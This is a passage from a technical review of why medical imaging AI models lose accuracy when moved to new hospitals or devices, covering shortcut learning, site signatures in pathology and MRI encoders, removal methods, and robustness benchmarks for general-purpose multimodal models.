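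Developers have a reason not to publish results when their model fails elsewhere, which would make published losses too small. Vague reporting has a similar effect. The abstract of *A histopathology image–based computer-aided classification study for oral squamous cell carcinoma* (Ren, Li and Chen, 2026) gives internal accuracy as 87.35% and 79.34% on two test sets, but reports only "stable performance" on 500 images from an outside hospital. Of those images, 20% showed cancer, compared with 76% and 87% in the two development collections, so a similar overall accuracy could hide quite different errors.

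Published results can also be biased towards larger losses, because a new method for making models robust looks better when the ordinary model it is compared with loses more accuracy. Srisermphoak and colleagues were testing such methods, and their best greyscale version of the prostate model improved at Radboud, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.78 at its home site. Their colour models are a fair comparison for that purpose but a poor guide to what a careful developer would release. It is hard to say which bias is stronger, though for commercial products, unreported failures seem the bigger worry.

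Errors in the home test can also exaggerate losses. Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, audited an autism-detection program with a reported accuracy of 0.999. They found five forms of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model before the test. With all five removed, balanced accuracy at unseen sites was 0.632. Two questionnaires, not the change of site, accounted for 0.362 of the gap, because their labels depended only on whether the sum of the answers reached a fixed score. Preventing the held-out site's scans from influencing the correction for scanner differences lowered the score by only 0.013. Ubaida and colleagues also cite a blind competition on the same problem, where leakage was much harder. The best entries had an unremarkable loss, from an AUROC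 of about 0.80 on the private test set to 0.72 at a site added later.

Comparing different studies is no substitute for testing one model in two places. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis on the eye disease macular degeneration, average sensitivity was 0.91 in studies with external validation and 0.90 in those without. It was also 0.91 for both desktop cameras and smartphones. These similar averages don't show that models stay accurate at new sites or on new devices, because each group contains different models and patients. Only two studies used smartphones, and the confidence interval for their specificity ran from 0.49 to 0.97.

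Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.92 for pleural effusion at the tested hospital. Without any information about the new hospital's machines or patients, the base rate implies even odds that its AUROC there will be 0.87 or lower, and about a one in four chance that it will be 0.82 or lower. Pneumothorax needs a separate forecast, because accuracy can fall sharply for one finding, as it did for ascites, while holding steady for related ones. If the model wrongly flags 10% of clear films at the tested hospital, a rate of 20% or 30% at the new one would be consistent with the breast screening results, even if AUROC barely changes. These odds come from specialised models, and a general-purpose model may be more or less robust, so they are only a rough guide.

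## Why the losses occur, and how far large-scale pretraining removes them

A base rate gives the same forecast for every model and every move to a new site or device. A forecaster can improve on it by knowing what goes wrong inside the model, because different faults produce different errors and need different repairs. Research on imaging models points to four main faults: reliance on a shortcut tied to the site, features that all shift together, features that encode the same finding differently at each site, and a decision threshold that no longer fits the new data.

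### Shortcuts tied to a site

In 2020, several research teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models to examine what such models learn. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with negative X-rays from the NIH. Even irrelevant differences between the two sources therefore correlated with the diagnosis. The model did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

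The team first ruled out other explanations. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish films. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so a difference in labelling was not the cause. The team then mapped which parts of each film most influenced the model. The maps often highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that shows the left or right side of the body, and the two sources used different styles of marker. When the team pasted a marker from a COVID film onto a negative one, the predicted odds of COVID rose, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

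If a model relies on a shortcut like this, its errors should follow the cue rather than the disease. Suppose a hospital stamps "ICU" on films from intensive care, where most of its effusions occur. A model trained there may learn to report an effusion whenever the stamp is present. It would then miss effusions at a hospital that uses no stamp and raise false alarms at one that stamps every bedside film.

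But a shortcut doesn't always lower accuracy at a new site. The COVID models also relied on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed between positive and negative films in the Spanish data too, so that cue could still work there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that external validation alone may not expose a model that relies on shortcuts. Such a model could pass the test and fail later, when the hospital changes how it positions patients.

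### Features that shift or change direction

The other three mechanisms don't require a misleading cue. They are easiest to see with a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on an encoder's frozen features to find out what information those features contain. The probe multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an encoder turns each chest film into just two numbers, and every film sits exactly at the average for its group. Researchers train the probe at hospital A, where films with an effusion are at (3, 1) and films without one are at (1, 1). The probe learns to ignore the second number and to flag a film if the first is above 2. They then use it unchanged at three other hospitals:

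| Hospital | Films with an effusion | Films without | Result of A's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | All correct |
| B | (7, 1) | (5, 1) | Flags every film |
| C | (3, 9) | (1, 9) | All correct |
| D | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | No better than guessing |

At hospital B, the first number is 4 higher for every film. This adds the same amount to every score, so films with an effusion still score above films without one, and AUROC is as high as at hospital A. But a threshold of 2 is far too low for hospital B. Raising it to 6 fixes this, and so does subtracting each hospital's average features before applying the probe.

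A threshold may stop fitting for reasons other than displacement. The scores may spread out or bunch together, or a change in prevalence may change the balance between missed cases and false alarms. In each case, AUROC can stay steady while the number of flagged cases rises sharply. Google's mammography system showed this pattern in London, although what happened to its features can't be determined from the results.

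A site signature is any trace in an image or its features that reveals the site or device the image came from. The second number is a perfect site signature for hospital C, since it identifies every film from there. It does no harm, because the probe does not use that number.

Hospital D is the hardest case. Its films are as easy to separate as A's and have the same average position, (2, 1), but an effusion changes the second number instead of the first. A's probe uses only the first number, which is 2 for every film from D, so neither a new threshold nor subtracting the average would help. The probe would need retraining on labelled films from D.

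| Mechanism | AUROC at the new site | Other signs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Falls if the cue and the finding come apart | Errors follow the cue | Remove the cue, or retrain on data in which it doesn't go with the finding |
| Uniform displacement | Holds | All scores rise or fall together | Subtract each site's average features, or reset the threshold |
| Different directions | Falls | A new threshold doesn't restore accuracy | Retrain on labelled local cases |
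| Threshold no longer fits | Holds | Many more or many fewer flags | Reset the threshold |

### Site signatures in pathology

Many developers now start from a large encoder pretrained by others on a vast collection of images, and add only a small classifier. An encoder that has seen slides from hundreds of laboratories might learn to disregard the differences between them. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested this on ten encoders for tissue slides in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue from patients with five types of cancer at five medical centres, and trained linear probes to identify either the cancer type or the centre.

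For all ten encoders, the probe identified the centre more accurately (93% to 99% correct) than the cancer type (69% to 83%). The team then examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the training patches with the most similar features. When the predicted cancer type was wrong, they checked whether the neighbours that caused the error came from the same centre as the patch. If the centre had no influence, one in five should have. With an encoder called Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. Patches that often caused errors of this kind also tended to cause errors in a linear probe.

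de Jong and colleagues summarised the problem in a robustness index, which looks at the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

If, on average, 30 of the 50 neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. The encoders scored from 0.74 (Phikon-v2) to 1.2 (Virchow2), and only Virchow2 scored above 1. One neighbour can count on both sides of the ratio, so an encoder that groups patches tightly by both cancer type and centre may score the same as one that groups them loosely by both. The team's tests included no unseen centre, so the results show that the centre influenced errors but not how far accuracy would fall at a new one.

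In a later, larger study, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 encoders on tissue of 28 biological classes from 34 centres and found that none was fully robust. They used a different scale for the index, so their scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that these scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for encoders with more training data (correlation 0.692).

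BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, describes one of the errors, in which a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. This is the same kind of shortcut as in the COVID case, but in a system built on a large pretrained encoder. The team's journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), also links a low index to poorer generalisation, which is the best evidence that the index is relevant to forecasting.

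Results are less clear-cut on PANDA-PLUS-Bench, which tests whether classifiers can recognise Gleason patterns, the growth patterns pathologists use to grade prostate cancer, on slides they haven't seen. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine slides from nine patients. Classifiers labelled 72% to 80% of patches correctly when trained on other patches from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% when the whole slide was new. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature, with 90% of patches traced to the right slide, but also the best accuracy on new slides. Virchow2, which had the best robustness index in the earlier study, tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides.

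Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking, and HistoEncoder had the advantage of larger patches. All nine slides came from one institution, so the losses came from moving to a new patient rather than a new hospital. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a strong signature makes a model fail.

### Does a site signature predict failure?

The most direct test of this comes from brain MRI. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, gathered 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets covering tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, dementia and healthy people. They compared eight ways of turning a scan into features, from a set of 26 simple image statistics to large pretrained encoders. The main task was to recognise the MRI sequence, the type of scan, which affects, for example, whether fluid looks bright or dark. Experts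 can do this easily, and every scan had a reliable label.

They trained a linear probe on 16 of the 17 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the eight encoders, plus a control version of one encoder with random weights. The results for new datasets are averages over the ten that contain more than one sequence. The last column, direction consistency, measures how similar the direction in which the features encode the sequence is across datasets.

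| Encoder and its pretraining | Identifies the dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset | Direction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalNet (MRI and CT, with labels) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| BrainIAC (brain MRI) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| BrainFM (brain MRI) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| SAM-Med3D (many organs, MRI and CT) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 3DINO (many organs, MRI, CT and PET) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
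| 3DINO with random weights (none) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Every encoder had a strong signature compared with the 0.06 expected from guessing the dataset. But 3DINO had the strongest signature and was also the most accurate on new datasets, while its random version had the weakest signature and did poorly. Signatures are also too common to be much use as a warning, since almost any numerical description of a scan seems to reveal where it came from. Another network, which was untrained, identified the dataset with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, and the 26 image statistics reached 0.92.

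Mammography results show a similar pattern. Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, drew two-dimensional maps of the features from five encoders. Images from different datasets were visibly separated on every map, including those of the two encoders that did best on outside data. This is weaker evidence than the MRI results because the team judged the separation by eye and on only two datasets.

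These findings are compatible with the link that Kömen and colleagues found between a low robustness index and poor generalisation. A signature test checks whether the features contain the site at all, while the index measures whether the site outweighs the biology, so an encoder's features can reveal the site even when the biology outweighs it. A shortcut requires a signature, but the site must also correlate with the label in the classifier's training data, as it did for the COVID films. The hospital should therefore barely change its forecast if it learns that an encoder can tell its films from the tested hospital's, but should change it a lot if it learns that nearly all the positive films in the training data came from one hospital.

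### What went wrong in the MRI encoders

If site signatures didn't cause the losses, a uniform displacement might have, as at hospital B. Luu and Tuchinov checked this by subtracting each dataset's average features before training and testing the probe. Because that average also depends on the mix of sequences in a dataset, they repeated the test with every sequence counting equally. This second version removes any uniform displacement, but it needs the new dataset's labels, so nobody could use it in practice. Neither version changed accuracy significantly for any encoder. The largest gain was 0.06, for 3DINO.

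That leaves the directions. To measure them, Luu and Tuchinov take the average features of each sequence within a dataset and subtract the centre of the dataset, which is the mean of those averages. The result, called an offset, shows how a sequence differs from the rest of its own dataset, wherever that dataset lies. For a new dataset h, direction consistency is

C(h) = average over sequences m of cos(offset of m in h, mean offset of m in the training datasets)

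The cosine is 1 if two offsets point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the chest X-ray example, the centre of hospital A is (2, 1), so its effusion offset is (3, 1) − (2, 1) = (1, 0). Hospital B's offset is (7, 1) − (6, 1), which is also (1, 0), so its consistency with A is 1 even though its centre is displaced from A's. Hospital D's offset is (2, 2) − (2, 1) = (0, 1), which is at right angles to A's, so its consistency with A is 0. A hospital with an offset of (1, 1) would have a consistency of about 0.71.

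Across all encoders and held-out datasets, consistency and accuracy on the new dataset had a rank correlation of 0.60. Some correlation is expected because the consistency score uses the new dataset's labels. But when Luu and Tuchinov calculated consistency only among the training datasets, it still predicted fairly well how the encoders would rank by accuracy on other datasets, with a correlation of 0.69 over 11 encoders and control versions. This version is useful before deployment because it needs no data from the new site. Another version, which sorts unlabelled scans from the new dataset into clusters, was worse at predicting which datasets would cause problems, with an average correlation of 0.37.

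BrainIAC shows that consistent directions aren't enough. Its offsets agreed in direction about as well as 3DINO's, but it reached only 0.50 on new datasets. The offsets were small compared with the variation among scans of the same sequence, so the groups overlapped.

The cause of the loss also depends on the label. When Luu and Tuchinov used the probes to predict the patient's sex, accuracy on new datasets was between 0.51 and 0.69, where chance is 0.50. The directions differed between datasets here too, but displacement caused some of the loss. Subtracting the averages raised the score of the simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.61, although it did little for the two broadly pretrained encoders. The same encoder could therefore lose accuracy on pneumothorax for one reason and on effusion for another. Luu and Tuchinov could not test diseases because the datasets shared too few disease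 labels, so it is still unknown how often the directions differ for diagnoses.

### Removing the site signal

Researchers have developed many methods for removing site information from features, in the hope that what remains will work anywhere. Luu and Tuchinov tried four:

- INLP repeatedly trains a classifier to identify the dataset and deletes the directions it uses.
- LEACE deletes all the directions that linearly predict the dataset in one step, while changing the features as little as possible.
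- CORAL adjusts each dataset so that its features have the same averages, spread and correlations as the training data.
- Adversarial training teaches a small network to alter the features until a classifier can no longer tell the datasets apart.

The methods removed much of the signal, and LEACE and CORAL removed most of it for every neural network. But none of the 32 combinations of method and encoder significantly improved recognition of the sequence on new datasets, and seven made it significantly worse.

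The two-number example shows why. Suppose most of the films from hospital D show an effusion, while A has equal numbers with and without. D's average is then near (2, 2), against (2, 1) at A, so the second number helps to tell the hospitals apart. That number also indicates an effusion at D, so deleting it removes information about both the hospital and D's effusions. In the MRI data, LEACE reduced balanced accuracy on the sequence by 0.14 to 0.24 within the training datasets, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.05. CORAL fails instead because matching averages and spreads doesn't turn a direction that points the wrong way.

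Some of this overlap may come from the data rather than the encoders. Seven of the 17 datasets contain only one sequence, so anything that identifies one of those datasets also identifies the sequence. A hospital that pools films from an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic would have a similar problem, because the ward is correlated with the disease. The clearest single result doesn't depend on this overlap. For 3DINO, INLP cut identification of the dataset from 0.95 to 0.67 with little loss of information about the sequence, but accuracy on new datasets did not improve, staying at 0.72.

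Removal can work when the problem is displacement. CORAL raised the simple image statistics' score on patient sex from 0.51 to 0.65. In pathology, Kömen and colleagues found that correcting stain colours and features after training considerably reduced errors due to the centre but did not eliminate them.

A newer approach retrains the encoder itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues retrained ten pathology encoders and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The most striking case was Phikon-v2, on lymph-node tissue from five Dutch centres that had not contributed to the retraining. Before the retraining, its features formed clusters that partly matched the centres and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained tumour. Afterwards, the clusters largely matched tumour and normal tissue, and the centres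 were mixed together. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a related method raised the index of every encoder by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9 in most cases.

Filiot and colleagues work mainly at Waiv, a company that publishes two of the retrained encoders. Their gains on practical tasks are more modest than the change in the index. The average score on a large set of slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation with measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. These benchmarks measure the general usefulness of the features, not how much accuracy a classifier loses at a new laboratory. The retraining clearly makes features less dependent on the centre, but a buyer would still need evidence that it reduces the accuracy loss, because the MRI results show that a weaker signature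 doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

### How far pretraining helps

Large-scale pretraining reduces the losses in some cases but hasn't removed them in any of these studies. In the MRI data, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D had balanced accuracies 0.23 and 0.20 higher than an untrained network on new datasets, and they beat it on each of the ten datasets. Their balanced accuracy was still about 0.25 lower on new datasets than within a dataset. BrainIAC and BrainFM were trained specifically on brain scans, but neither was significantly better than the untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov suggest that training on a wide range of scanners and organs matters more than training on the target organ, but this is only a hypothesis because there were just two encoders of each kind.

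Image preparation had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Changing how the scans' brightness was rescaled raised MedicalNet's accuracy on new datasets from 0.44 to 0.60, while applying MedicalNet's scaling to 3DINO's inputs lowered its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62. MedicalNet's gain of 0.16 was larger than any gain from the removal methods, and it came from a step that a hospital might never record. For the chest films, the nearest equivalent is the windowing during export.

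The broadest comparison of pretrained encoders is the mammography benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues took 15 encoders, trained a linear probe on one dataset for each of three tasks, and tested the probes on 12 outside datasets. The tasks were judging breast density, predicting the radiologist's BI-RADS category (a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks) and detecting cancer. On density and BI-RADS, the average AUROC was 0.092 lower on outside data. On cancer it was 0.017 higher, but the datasets define cancer differently and some contain unusually many cancers, so this doesn't show that the encoders work better on outside data.

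The loss of 0.092 is larger than the median of 0.055 in the earlier comparison of specialised models. The tasks and datasets differ too much to conclude that pretraining increased the loss, and a developer could build a better system than a probe on frozen features. But the benchmark results are no reason to assume that a model will lose less because it starts from a large pretrained encoder.

The table shows the average AUROC on outside data for five of the encoders:

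| Encoder | Pretraining | BI-RADS | Density | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammo-FM | Mammograms with clinical reports | 0.688 | 0.846 | 0.714 |
| MaMA | Mammograms with text generated from patient records | 0.646 | 0.865 | 0.718 |
| DINOv3 | Ordinary images | 0.635 | 0.848 | 0.677 |
| DINOv3-EMBED | DINOv3, then one collection of mammograms | 0.601 | 0.853 | 0.626 |
| RAD-DINO | Radiology images | 0.588 | 0.845 | 0.565 |

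DINOv3 was not trained specifically on mammograms, yet it ranked third of 15 encoders on both BI-RADS and cancer. Further training on a single mammogram collection made it worse on both tasks and only slightly better on density. The top two encoders were trained on mammograms paired with text, so medical training can help, but training on many mammograms did not by itself improve results on these two tasks.

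More data doesn't reliably help either. The pathology index tended to rise with the amount of training data. But Virchow2, which trained on about twice as many slides as its predecessor Virchow, did slightly worse on the new slides of PANDA-PLUS-Bench (47% against 51%). Robustness seems to be a fairly stable property of an encoder. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), a newer measure ranked 20 encoders in much the same order on different datasets, with a correlation of about 0.90.

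The most useful figures for forecasting in the mammography benchmark may be the rank correlations between an encoder's AUROC at its original site and its average AUROC at other sites, which were 0.89 for BI-RADS, 0.76 for density and 0.61 for cancer. When this correlation is strong, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line", the model that does better at the original site will probably also do better at a new one. The correlation was weaker for density than for BI-RADS. Many encoders scored between 0.93 and 0.95 for density at the original site, and such small differences are a poor guide to which will do best at a new site.

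A model with a higher average across sites may not perform better at a particular one. Mammo-FM's lead over MaMA on BI-RADS came from two of the five outside datasets, one of mammograms scanned from film and one of mammograms taken with a contrast agent. The two encoders performed about equally well on the other three. A clinic with standard digital machines would therefore have gained little by choosing Mammo-FM for its higher average, though a clinic with an archive of scanned films might have gained a great deal.

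## Whether the imaging record predicts failures of general-purpose models

Every loss described so far comes from a model built or adapted for a single imaging task. GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from those models in their training data, their size and how people prompt them, so a forecaster has to decide how much of the record still applies. The three serious answers are recurrence (the same failures will happen again), shrinkage (broad training makes them small) and relocation (they move to parts of the system that specialised models don't have, such as the prompt).

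### Recurrence, shrinkage and relocation

The argument that these failures will recur in general-purpose models starts with the vision encoder, since medical knowledge can't make up for detail the encoder loses. Even with wide pretraining, the best MRI encoders still lost about 0.25 in balanced accuracy on new datasets. If the failures do recur, a frontier model given images of the same patients from two devices will lose about as much accuracy as a specialised model would. The loss will also be uneven, as it was when the liver network failed completely on ascites.

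A specialised model is often trained on data from the hospital where it is first tested, so part of its drop in performance elsewhere is the loss of that advantage. A general-purpose model has no such advantage to lose, unless its training data happened to include the tested hospital's films. Without them, it could not have learned that an "ICU" stamp at that hospital goes with effusion. This is a better argument for shrinkage than the usual one, which is that a model trained on much of the internet has already been exposed to most kinds of device. On this argument, shrinkage predicts small changes in both directions, with the model doing better at the new hospital about as often as it does worse.

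The argument for relocation starts with the model's inputs. A general-purpose model takes a prompt and perhaps a clinical note as well as the image, and hospitals can also differ in how many images they send and in what format. If relocation is right, a hospital could lose little accuracy by replacing its X-ray machine but a lot by rewording the prompt.

These answers are compatible, and different answers may hold for different models. The most useful tests change one factor and hold the rest constant, but few tests of frontier models do this.

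### CLIP and the argument about what it had seen

The evidence on shrinkage goes back the furthest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Most techniques for making models robust gave no protection against natural changes in the images. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often didn't carry over to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it was far from closing the gap in accuracy between original and changed images.

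A better classifier usually scores higher on new images too, so researchers needed a way to separate robustness from general skill. Taori and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original score reach on them

On a graph of new accuracy against original accuracy, ordinary models fall close to a line. This is the "accuracy on the line" pattern from the mammography benchmark. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line.

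OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford and colleagues described in 2021, was far above the trend for ordinary models. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, and it classifies an image by finding the description that fits best, without any training on ImageNet. CLIP and ResNet-101, an ordinary network, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. If ResNet-101 is typical of ordinary models at that level, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches was 35 points. But CLIP still lost 16 points between photographs and sketches, and a hospital would have to deal with a drop like that even if other models did worse.

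CLIP was also weak on satellite images, traffic signs and tumours in lymph nodes. It classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, which is worse than very simple classifiers, and Radford and colleagues found almost no similar digits in its training data. This suggested that CLIP may have done well on the other tests because its training data contained similar images, rather than because it was robust.

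In 2022, Fang and colleagues compared possible causes of CLIP's robustness and found that it came mainly from the variety of its training images, with little contribution from the captions or the training method. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, tested whether CLIP does well because its training images resemble the test images. The team removed the training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's images did. CLIP models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than equally capable models trained on ImageNet, so close resemblance to the test images can't fully explain CLIP's robustness.

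In 2024 Mayilvahanan's group ran a stricter test, removing entire styles, such as drawings and paintings, from the training data. They found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on those styles depended on having been trained on them. The two results are compatible. Applied to chest films, they suggest that a model doesn't need to have been trained on the new hospital's films, or near-copies of them, but probably does need to have been trained on films of that general kind.

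### The same page, scanned and photographed

CLIP is small by today's standards. The cleanest tests of frontier models under a change of device use documents, because anyone can print a page and photograph it. *MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took 850 digital pages in 17 languages, printed them or showed them on a screen, and photographed each one three times. The photographs include bent paper, glare, shadows and odd angles. The models had to turn each image back into text, tables and formulas, and were scored from 0 to 100.

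| Model and release | Digital page | Photograph | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro preview, November 2025 | 90.4 | 85.1 | 5.3 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro, February 2026 | 78.9 | 72.8 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 22.6 |
| Average of 8 general-purpose models | | | 13.5 |
| Average of 13 specialised models | | | 19.6 |

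On average, the general-purpose models lost less accuracy on photographed pages than the specialised models did, but the losses varied widely. GPT-5.2's score fell further than the scores of ten of the 13 specialised models. It had scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 on the digital pages, so a buyer choosing among these three by those scores would have picked the one that lost most. Gemini 3 Pro's loss was small. It had drafted labels for some difficult passages, which people then corrected, and this may have raised its scores a little. However, this is unlikely to explain the small loss, because the digital and photographed versions share the same labels.

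Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, separated the causes by reproducing the same 1,355 pages in five ways. The table shows two frontier models and two versions of PaddleOCR-VL, a specialised document reader with under a billion parameters:

| Model | Flatbed or similar scan | Bent paper | Photo of a screen | Difficult light | Tilted camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
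| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (2025) | 92.1 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (2026) | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed, while GPT-5.2 lost 9 points when the camera was tilted. Both lost less than in the MDPBench test. Cui and colleagues probably made their test easier by using only English and Chinese pages, comparing the photographs with scans instead of digital originals, and turning sideways or upside-down pictures the right way up.

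The two PaddleOCR-VL versions in the table are about the same size, but the older one lost nearly 15 points to tilt and the newer one lost 2, which is evidence against the idea that size protects a model. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on many kinds of distortion. Most of them work at Baidu, which makes PaddleOCR-VL, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but it agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding on CLIP. Specialised readers have kept improving, and the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (September 2026) gives Xiaomi's system an overall score of 95.2 on the same five sets of pictures.

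Users can sometimes recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the model. In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran photographed pages through commercial software that flattens them. On English pages, the original PaddleOCR-VL had an error score of 10.5 on digital originals, 37.5 on photographs and 15.9 on flattened photographs. Most of the photographs were digitally simulated, so the software may work less well on real ones.

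Models also differ in how they fail. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) compares 17 general-purpose models under varied lighting, screens and capture methods. Models with similar overall accuracy often failed under quite different conditions, so one frontier model's response to glare is weak evidence of how another will respond.

A phone photo of a page is a worse picture than the original, and all 23 systems in the MDPBench test lost accuracy on the photographs, as one would expect when detail disappears. Chest films from another maker's X-ray machine may differ without being worse. Shrinkage predicts changes in both directions for images like these, and the document tests can't be used to check that prediction. The tests apply most directly to a doctor who photographs a monitor with a phone. They are a poor guide to camera traps, cars and satellites, where a new sensor may record different colours or wavelengths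 instead of a distorted copy of the same scene.

### From teaching cases to one hospital's patients

RadM-Bench is the closest medical test of a change of site. Wu, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave ten models 360 English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public website, and 360 routine cases in Chinese from one hospital in China. Each model received the patient's history, with or without images selected by a radiologist, and listed five possible diagnoses in order. A complete diagnosis earned 3 points and a vaguer one 1 or 2. The team multiplied each diagnosis's points by a weight that fell from 1.0 for first place to 0.2 for fifth, and kept the highest result for each case.

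| Model | Teaching, history only | Teaching, with images | Hospital, history only | Hospital, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking (preview of 17 April 2025) | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o (20 November 2024) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

With images, o3 fell from 1.14 on the teaching cases to 0.79 on the hospital cases. InternVL3-78B, an open Chinese model, rose from 0.48 to 0.75, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also Chinese, rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Wu and colleagues describe all four proprietary models as declining, but in their figures Gemini 2.0 Flash did not change and GPT-4o dropped by only 0.04. Shrinkage would produce changes in both directions, but not changes as large as o3's and InternVL3's.

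The table also shows that o3, given only the history, scored higher on the hospital cases than on the teaching cases. Adding images raised its score by 0.66 on the teaching cases but by only 0.20 on the hospital cases. The smaller gain may reflect the number of images rather than difficulty with the hospital's images, since teaching cases had a median of six images and hospital cases a median of two.

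The hospital's histories were also about twice as long. Rare diseases made up 46% of the teaching cases but only 9% of the hospital's. Most models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching set, where rare cases tend to be textbook examples. Wu and colleagues' separate scores for rare and common diseases allow an estimate of this effect. With images, o3 scored 1.26 on rare teaching cases and 1.04 on common ones. If only 9% of the teaching cases had been rare, its average would have been about 1.06 instead of 1.14. The mix of rare and common diseases therefore explains roughly 0.08 of the 0.35 points that o3 lost, or about a quarter.

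The team translated the hospital's Chinese histories into English and ran the history-only test again. All ten models scored lower, including o3, which fell from 0.59 to 0.40, so the Chinese text was probably not what limited o3's score. However, the machine translation may have lost clinical detail, and the test can't show how o3 would have done with histories a doctor had written in English.

Prior exposure is harder to rule out. Eurorad has published cases since 1999, and proprietary models may well have been trained on them. If o3 was, it had an advantage on the teaching set, and losing that advantage explains part of its decline. Wu and colleagues did not test for memorised cases. RadM-Bench is therefore good evidence that scores on public teaching cases can mislead a hospital, but poor evidence about the effect of the hospital's scanners. It also has little bearing on the bedside film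 problem, since only eight of the 720 cases consisted of X-rays alone.

### Hard images and new devices

Some tests that sound relevant to a change of device do not measure its effect. *ReXInTheWild* (Banerjee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 955 multiple-choice questions about 484 ordinary photographs with medical content, such as a swollen joint or an unusual posture. Gemini 3 Pro (preview version, November 2025) answered 78% correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 72%, GPT-5 (August 2025) 68%, and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, 37%.

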